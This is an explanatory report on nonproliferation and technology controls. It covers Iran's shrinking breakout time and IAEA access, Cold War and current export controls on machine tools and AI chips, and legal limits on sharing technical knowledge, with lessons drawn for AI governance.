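The limits covered the enrichment work still to do and the work Iran's plants could do in a day, two of the three numbers in the calculation. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), a study by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, lists the limits and the dates on which Iran later broke them. Iran could run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, at a single plant at Natanz. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.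 That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. The deal also restricted research on better centrifuges, banned uranium metal production for 15 years and gave inspectors extra access.

A rough calculation shows how these limits add up to a year. An IR-1 performs about 0.8 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them perform about 4,050. Producing a significant quantity would have taken about 4,400 SWU, or 13 months, if Iran had used its permitted stockpile first and then natural uranium. This ignores the centrifuges that Iran had in storage and could have reinstalled. A cap on centrifuges was not enough by itself, because the same machines could have finished much sooner with a large stockpile of 20% uranium.

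Supporters of the deal valued the warning time and the inspections. Critics objected that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that Iran kept its enrichment plant and its expertise. The United States withdrew in May 2018, before the deal had run long enough to show which side was right. The first breach that Lincy and Milhollin record came in July 2019, when Iran enriched uranium above the 3.67% limit. Iran reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April.

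### From a year to a week

By May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons within about a week, and for eight in less than two weeks.

Lincy and Milhollin assumed that each weapon would need 20 kg of 90% uranium in gas form, of which about 16 kg would end up in the finished core. The IAEA describes Iran's stockpile as enriched "up to" 60%, so they cautiously used 54%, and they set the tails at 1%. Each weapon would then take 33.6 kg of feed and 96 SWU. Iran's two main plants could together perform about 130 SWU a day, so the 480 SWU for five weapons would take just under four days if the plants ran perfectly. Lincy and Milhollin call this a theoretical minimum and expect the real time to be longer, because some centrifuges might perform badly or Iran might choose not to use them all.

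The rise in enrichment level shortened the breakout time more than the new centrifuges did. Iran's capacity had grown to about 47,000 SWU a year, nearly 12 times what the deal allowed. Over the same period, the work needed for a significant quantity had fallen by a factor of more than 30, from about 4,400 SWU to about 130.

### When the inspectors left

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and then withdrew its staff, according to a later agency report that Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran and the agency agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

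The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their attacks hit several more nuclear sites. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final settlement. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

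The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also could not account for another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said a year earlier that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

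The IAEA could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted the uranium to a weapon, though it had not found that Iran had done so. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% stockpile probably survived the 2025 strikes, while Iranian officials say the damage has stopped all enrichment. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

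Without inspectors, the range of estimates for breakout time becomes very wide. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, calculated how long a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges would need to enrich enough uranium for five weapons. It would take 15 days starting from the stockpile enriched to 60%, five months from uranium enriched to 5%, and a year and four months from natural uranium. These figures exclude the time to build the plant. Whether Iran needs weeks or years depends largely on whether it can recover its uranium, and the IAEA cannot check that.

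Each side blames the other for the loss of access. *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany see no technical reason why inspectors cannot return. Iran replies that the attacks caused the standoff and that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. Whoever is right, the attacks may have destroyed many of the centrifuges, but they also ended the near-daily inspections that made the earlier estimates possible.

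### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for a weapon, usually still in the form of a gas, so it leaves out the time needed to turn that uranium into a weapon. Before the 2025 strikes, estimates of how long that work would take Iran ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. The strikes damaged facilities for making uranium metal and killed several senior scientists, which probably lengthened the time. But a state can develop the explosives and firing system while it is still enriching, in small laboratories that outsiders would struggle to find. Iran could also build on earlier work, since the IAEA concluded that it had run a coordinated weapons programme from 1999 to 2003.

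The usual calculation also covers only known plants. Lincy and Milhollin write that no country has diverted material from inspected sites and dashed for a bomb, probably because the country would risk being discovered and attacked before it finished. A secret plant looks more attractive, and better centrifuges make it easier to hide. They estimate that 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges would fit into about 3,000 square metres, twice the ice surface of a hockey rink, and could turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for one weapon in four months. Iran secretly built its Fordow plant to hold about that many centrifuges, and the site became public only in 2009.

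Satellite images can reveal construction but often not its purpose. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, described an underground facility that Iran was building unusually fast, midway between the Isfahan nuclear site and another site called Pickaxe Mountain. The institute could not determine the facility's purpose but did not rule out a nuclear use, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026).

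Breakout time does not measure whether a government wants a bomb. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants and a large stock of plutonium, yet few governments treat this as an emergency. The IAEA deliberately leaves intentions out when it maps the routes a state could take to a weapon. This keeps its technical work even-handed, but other governments still have to judge intentions before they decide what to do.

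Governments also need time to act on a warning. A year may be plenty for a government ready to bomb a plant but far too little for one that must assemble a coalition for sanctions. A breakout estimate therefore means little until we compare it with the time a response would take, and the same would be true of any warning-time measure for AI research.

### Stopping just short

Many countries have stayed within reach of a nuclear weapon for decades without making one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, and they usually judge it by whether a country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The dataset in *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists such plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of those countries built nuclear weapons, so a plant by itself is a poor predictor of a bomb. It is also a much cruder measure than breakout time, because a small laboratory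 can count the same as an industrial plant unless researchers separate them by size.

Whether latency makes a country safer is less clear. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that it can deter attack because a rival may fear that aggression would push the country into building a bomb, that the country could build one during a long war and retaliate later, or that it secretly has one already. Using statistical comparisons and case studies, he finds that latency can strengthen deterrence and bring influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races. In his account, the benefits are greatest when the country convincingly shows that it is not trying to build a weapon.

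Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more doubtful. In their statistical study, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), they examine whether latent states gain some of the protection that nuclear weapons are supposed to give or mostly attract suspicion and pressure. They conclude that latency is not an easy substitute for a bomb and has drawbacks of its own.

In both lines of research, a link between latency and conflict may not be causal, because countries with dangerous neighbours have more reason to build these plants and are also more likely to end up in conflicts. Few countries have been latent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of latency from that of dangerous neighbours. Iran had a breakout time of days in June 2025, and its enemies attacked anyway. This counts against the idea that latency reliably deters attacks, though it fits Fuhrmann's view that latency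 is dangerous when rivals doubt a country's restraint.

Any threshold also gives states a reason to stop just below it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a state can enrich uranium to 60%, which takes about 98% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and still truthfully say that it has neither weapons-grade material nor a bomb. In January 2023 inspectors at Iran's Fordow plant found particles enriched to 84%, although they later confirmed that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60%.

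The case for thresholds is that a state waiting below one still has no bomb, and that a clear line helps other governments agree in advance on what they will not accept. A limit on breakout time is harder to exploit than a limit on enrichment level, because breakout time also depends on the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges. But a state can still work out how much capacity it may keep, so the threshold has to be far enough from a bomb that other governments can detect a state crossing it and respond before the bomb is finished. When Iran was enriching to 60% with thousands of centrifuges running, other governments had about a week to do so.

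## What have export controls on machine tools and chipmaking equipment achieved?

The nuclear suppliers' lists are part of a much larger system of export controls. Governments also require licences to export other dual-use goods, including certain machine tools, computer chips and chipmaking equipment. These goods are harder to control than centrifuges because thousands of companies need them for lawful work, and exporters lose far more money when a government blocks a sale.

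### How an export control works

Officials write export controls as a list of products. Most entries include a technical threshold, so that an exporter can tell whether a particular model needs a licence. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments barred exporters from selling the Soviet bloc any milling machine that could move along more than two axes. Milling machines cut metal with a rotating tool, and extra axes let them cut more complicated curves.

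The American rules on AI chips use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2023 version of the rules set the main threshold at 4,800.

Exporters of listed products apply for a licence, and officials consider the product, the buyer and the stated use. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the usual checks at the time. The buyer declared what the goods were for and promised not to pass them on, and the buyer's government certified that they had arrived. These checks work only if the buyer is honest or somebody visits the site.

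No list can include every useful product, so governments add catch-all rules. These require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are going to a dangerous user or use. The United States also keeps an Entity List of companies that American firms may supply only with a licence. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, anyone selling advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide enough information, officials will presume the seller knew about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

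The United States also claims authority over some goods outside its borders. Its re-export rules cover American products that a foreign buyer wants to sell on. Its foreign direct product rule also covers certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory contains American machines, so this rule lets the United States restrict sales of chips that have never entered the country. Allies have long resented such claims. In the 1980s the United States was the only Western country with re-export controls, and Wrubel writes that some of its partners thought these controls infringed their sovereignty.

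### CoCom and the propeller machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members, which by 1984 were the United States, 13 NATO allies and Japan, agreed on what to withhold from communist countries and kept separate lists for nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use industrial products. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell one of the more sensitive items.

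This unanimity rule let the United States block sales by its allies, but it also let any ally block a tougher list. Strict rules hurt the Europeans more, because trade with the East made up 2 to 6% of the larger European countries' trade but only 1.7% of American exports. CoCom also had no treaty, no penalties for members that ignored its decisions, and a permanent staff of about a dozen.

A CoCom member could evade the veto by exporting without asking for approval. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Investigators found that France had already exported comparable machines there without consulting CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom refused the American request.

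The best-known breach began in 1980. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American, had told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading company called Wako Koeki.

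Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided them. The companies told their governments that the equipment was a simpler, permitted type for a civilian facility in Leningrad, but Japanese and Norwegian engineers installed it in a Soviet shipyard. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

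Japanese export officials did not question the application, and Norway had only six people overseeing its licences. Accounts conflict on how the sales were discovered. In one, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence in 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. American defence officials said they had worked out from a series of clues that the sales had happened. A Detroit newspaper made the sales public in April 1987.

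A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The convictions covered only spare parts and software that the company supplied later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed. Japan also barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, and King's College London estimates that the ban lost the company more than $100 million in business. The chairman and president of its parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Both governments then tightened their laws and hired more licensing staff.

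### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. King's College London found claims of damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate it.

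The timing makes the larger claims doubtful. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, so they cannot explain any improvement before then. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, two years before the scandal, that the Soviet Union had been working on quieter submarines as a priority for about ten years. A press clipping in the CIA archive credits better-made engines and sound-absorbing hull coatings as well. American officials eventually disagreed about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

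Toshiba also said that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious motive for saying this, and American officials replied that the submarines went silent only after the Japanese machines arrived. But the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found that French, British, Italian and West German companies sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

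The Toshiba machines probably helped the Soviet Union make good propellers faster, but they were one part of a long effort. The Norwegian finding, if right, is more damaging to CoCom's record than the Toshiba sale itself, because stopping Toshiba would have closed only one of several routes, and Western governments had failed to stop the others for a decade.

### A weaker successor

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its members kept their control list until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar's 42 members, including Russia, still agree on control lists by consensus. But each government decides whether to approve its own exports, and no other member can veto them. A buyer refused by one country can therefore apply to another without anyone breaking a rule.

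The Wassenaar Arrangement was designed for arms and dual-use goods in general, and its members have no agreed adversary. It is poorly suited to keeping a technology from a particular country, especially since Russia can block additions to the control list. For advanced chips, the United States therefore negotiated directly with the few countries that make the essential machines.

### One company's machines

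A chip factory makes circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. It steers the light through a near-vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors, because air and ordinary lenses would absorb it.

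Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. This makes EUV lithography an unusually good chokepoint, because one government's licensing decision can cut off the whole supply. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates production of the most advanced chips, depends on these machines. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.

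In October 2022 the United States went much further, requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold to China and for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The measures support each other, because a country that can't buy the chips may try to make them, and vice versa.

American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their customers. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands began licensing ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up before these rules took effect. China accounted for about 14% of ASML's sales in 2022 and 36% in 2024, mostly from older machines that were still legal to ship.

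Those machines can print finer patterns than they were designed for if the factory exposes each layer several times. Every extra step takes time and can introduce defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its "7-nanometre" chips this way. The number is now mostly a label for a manufacturing generation, and newer generations have lower numbers.

Lithography machines also need spare parts, software and visiting engineers, so governments keep some control after the sale. The Soviet buyers planned for this dependence, since their first contract for the propeller machines included five years of service and spare parts. The United States has been pressing its allies to stop maintaining advanced equipment in China, but they have been reluctant because maintenance provides steady income and Chinese customers could retaliate.

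### Changing the rules on AI chips

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, redesigned its products to stay within each threshold. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections to China. In October 2023 the United States stopped those sales by basing the limits on total processing performance and a related measure of density. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance was about 2,370, about half the main threshold.

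The Trump administration later began to allow some chip exports to China in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). That December he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 chip for a 25% share.

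By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since said that it stopped H200 shipments to China. Some H200s still reached China. A Chinese university with close military ties bought some in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to a Reuters report described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

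Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst and former Defense Department official, puts the total in billions of dollars and says that some chips reached military research organisations, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). In one case in Texas, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A change in official policy can matter more than smuggling, since the Commerce Department was willing to license more than six times as many chips in 2026 as the central estimate for 2024.

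Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. Engineers in China used chips in Malaysia over the internet, for example, so no controlled goods entered China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

A November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (roughly 760 H200s) to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several linked sites. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, if the company files a report.

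### Megaspeed and Congress

The government issued that rule during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. Investigators had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had also had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

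Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members. On 1 December he told lawmakers under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China but that the company had never knowingly sold any to a customer who would divert them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

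The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. According to a congressional summary, the department had also shared draft conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia, which asked two potential buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for comments. Similarly, in the Toshiba case, Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a trade ministry memo had explained to Toshiba Machine how to get around CoCom's rules. In both cases, the officials who policed exports worked in a ministry that was also responsible for promoting trade.

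Members of both parties want to attach new controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four proposals:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over sales of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling.
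- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad.

Supporters of the bills want to stop presidents from bargaining the controls away. The argument for leaving presidents some discretion is that controls depend on allies, who may respond badly to compulsion. A government paper from the Toshiba affair, now in the CIA archive, opposed mandatory sanctions for this reason and noted that Japan and Norway had agreed to strengthen their own export control systems. Beijing has called the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress was still considering the bills on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy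 group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

### How far behind is China?

The controls have not stopped China from making AI chips. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, expects revenue from these chips to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of dies a year (dies are the pieces of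 silicon inside finished chips).

But the gap with Nvidia may still be widening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The first figure is double the highest public estimate. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is both improving its chips and making more of them.

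These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis asks how many dies China could make and whether they could meet much of its own demand. The Council on Foreign Relations compares finished computing power with that of the world leader, and there are several obstacles to turning dies into working AI systems.

The first is manufacturing quality. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does from a similar process, and it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei has developed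 its own version, but it is unclear how quickly Chinese suppliers can produce it in quantity.

SMIC has also been stuck at about 7 nanometres for some time. It was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, four years after TSMC. By the end of 2025 TSMC had begun mass-producing 2-nanometre chips, but a Huawei phone processor that engineers took apart in 2026 was still made with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. The processor packed components more densely than before but remained much less efficient than foreign rivals, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen Chinese chip designers are now competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity.

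Chinese AI companies behave as if computing power is scarce. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is growing. Part of this shortage comes from booming demand, which has strained supplies in other countries too.

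The evidence that export controls cause delay is therefore strong, particularly for the manufacturing equipment. Whether a delay is enough depends on the danger. A country needs a certain amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, however much its rivals have. If a dangerous use of AI similarly requires a fixed amount of computing power, China's growing output will eventually reach it, even as the gap with Nvidia widens. If the danger comes from having the most capable AI systems in the world, the gap matters more.

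### Do controls speed up substitution?

Nvidia and AMD argue that export controls encourage China to build a complete chip industry of its own. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Jensen Huang has since said Nvidia's share has fallen to zero. Chinese designers now have a large home market without their strongest competitor, and they use the revenue to develop better chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

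Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the American rules. The H200 episode is a partial test of this argument. Washington offered to sell China a better chip, but no shipments followed for at least five months, and Tom's Hardware describes Beijing as pushing companies towards Chinese hardware. Relaxing the controls did not quickly restore Nvidia's market, perhaps because Beijing always intended to replace Nvidia, or because the earlier restrictions had convinced it never to rely on an American supplier again. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift irreversible whatever Washington does. These observers have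 an interest in making the controls look futile, but the lack of H200 shipments in those months fits their claim.

The argument is stronger against bans on chips than against bans on chipmaking equipment. A chip ban sends customers to Huawei, while an equipment ban limits how many of them Huawei can supply. Equipment bans also encourage substitutes, but these take much longer to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one. If they are right, China will start making chips with EUV more than a decade after the Dutch refusal of 2019.

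## Can know-how be controlled once people can carry or publish it?

Former ASML engineers helped to build China's prototype EUV machine, and Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs home from his job in the Netherlands. Customs officers inspecting cargo would have missed both transfers. Export law therefore also covers knowledge, although it mostly affects students, teachers and engineers doing ordinary work.

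### How the law reaches knowledge

The main American rules on dual-use exports are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A blueprint, a process recipe or a spoken explanation can qualify. For most listed products, only the information responsible for the controlled performance needs a licence, so a general textbook on machine tools does not need one.

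An engineer can export technology by emailing it abroad or by sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. The second is called a deemed export, and the law treats such a release of controlled technology or source code as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Green card holders do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that merely being able to access technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one.

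Two exclusions keep most academic science outside these rules. One covers published information, which anyone may share once it is publicly available without restrictions. The other covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret.

The second exclusion follows NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. Three years earlier, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but very little of it from open university research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify the work if national security required secrecy.

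The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports also covers technology that people send abroad electronically. It can require a licence for technical assistance, such as training or advice, linked to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. It has no general deemed-export rule, but the assistance rule covers assistance given to foreign residents visiting the EU. Its research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only basic science, not work with a mainly practical aim. The Netherlands used an earlier version of this law to require an export licence for research on the H5N1 flu virus.

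Britain also vets the people who will learn the technology. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. The government extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt. Officials assess the applicant and the planned research, so they don't have to predict every document the applicant might see.

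### A student, a recipe and a conference paper

Suppose a student from China joins an American laboratory that studies how to etch finer patterns into silicon. An equipment company has given the laboratory a confidential recipe listing the gases, temperatures and timings for one of its machines. The recipe is controlled technology, and exporting it to China requires a licence. Showing it to the student counts as an export to China, called a deemed export, so her professor must get a licence first. He wouldn't need one if she had a green card. He can let her walk past the running machine without a licence, because that reveals nothing about the recipe.

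The rules treat her own results differently. If she discovers a better way to etch silicon and the laboratory has accepted no limits on publication, her work is fundamental research, so she can discuss it with anyone and present it at a conference in Shanghai. The company may read her paper first to check that it doesn't reveal the recipe. But if the company has the right to stop her publishing her own results, the laboratory loses the exemption, and sharing her discovery may need a licence too.

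The outcome depends on the researcher's nationality and the contract the laboratory signed, and hardly at all on how useful her discovery would be to a foreign army. She might need a licence to read an old recipe even though she could publish a better one without permission.

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over a contract of this kind. He was working on an Air Force project to steer drones using plasma, and he gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data. He also took project data to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was restricted. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the separate and stricter law on arms exports, and a judge sentenced him to four years. An appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was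 breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the official list of munitions. The warnings made that fairly easy to prove, but a scientist who had honestly misread the rules would be much harder to convict.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further than export law. Under it, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their explosive material is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

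In 1979 the government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine, *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons factories. A federal judge blocked his article because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He also reasoned that a mistaken ban, unlike a nuclear war, could later be reversed.

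The secret was already getting out. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory had mistakenly left a revealing report on the open shelves of its library, and that September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before any higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the magazine published the article.

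Secrecy had worked better 40 years earlier, when a few physicists kept it voluntarily. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One paper reported that graphite was an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had ruled out graphite because they measured it wrongly, and they chose heavy water, which they never got enough of. The secret was a single measurement, and the few people who knew it all wanted to keep it from Germany. Even then, a more careful German experiment would have revealed it.

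### When an explanation is also a tool

Computer code complicates these rules because people can both read it as an explanation and run it. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Officials let a book of printed source code leave the country but required a licence for a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and sued when he learned he would need a licence to publish it. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students, won a similar ruling from a different appeals court in 2000.

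Both victories were limited. The court in Bernstein's case withdrew its opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before the judges could settle the question. As Mark and Scher note, the Bernstein decision does not bind other courts. The Junger decision is still precedent in its region, but the judges said courts should also consider what code does when it runs. Lawyers have since had the same argument about files for 3D-printed guns.

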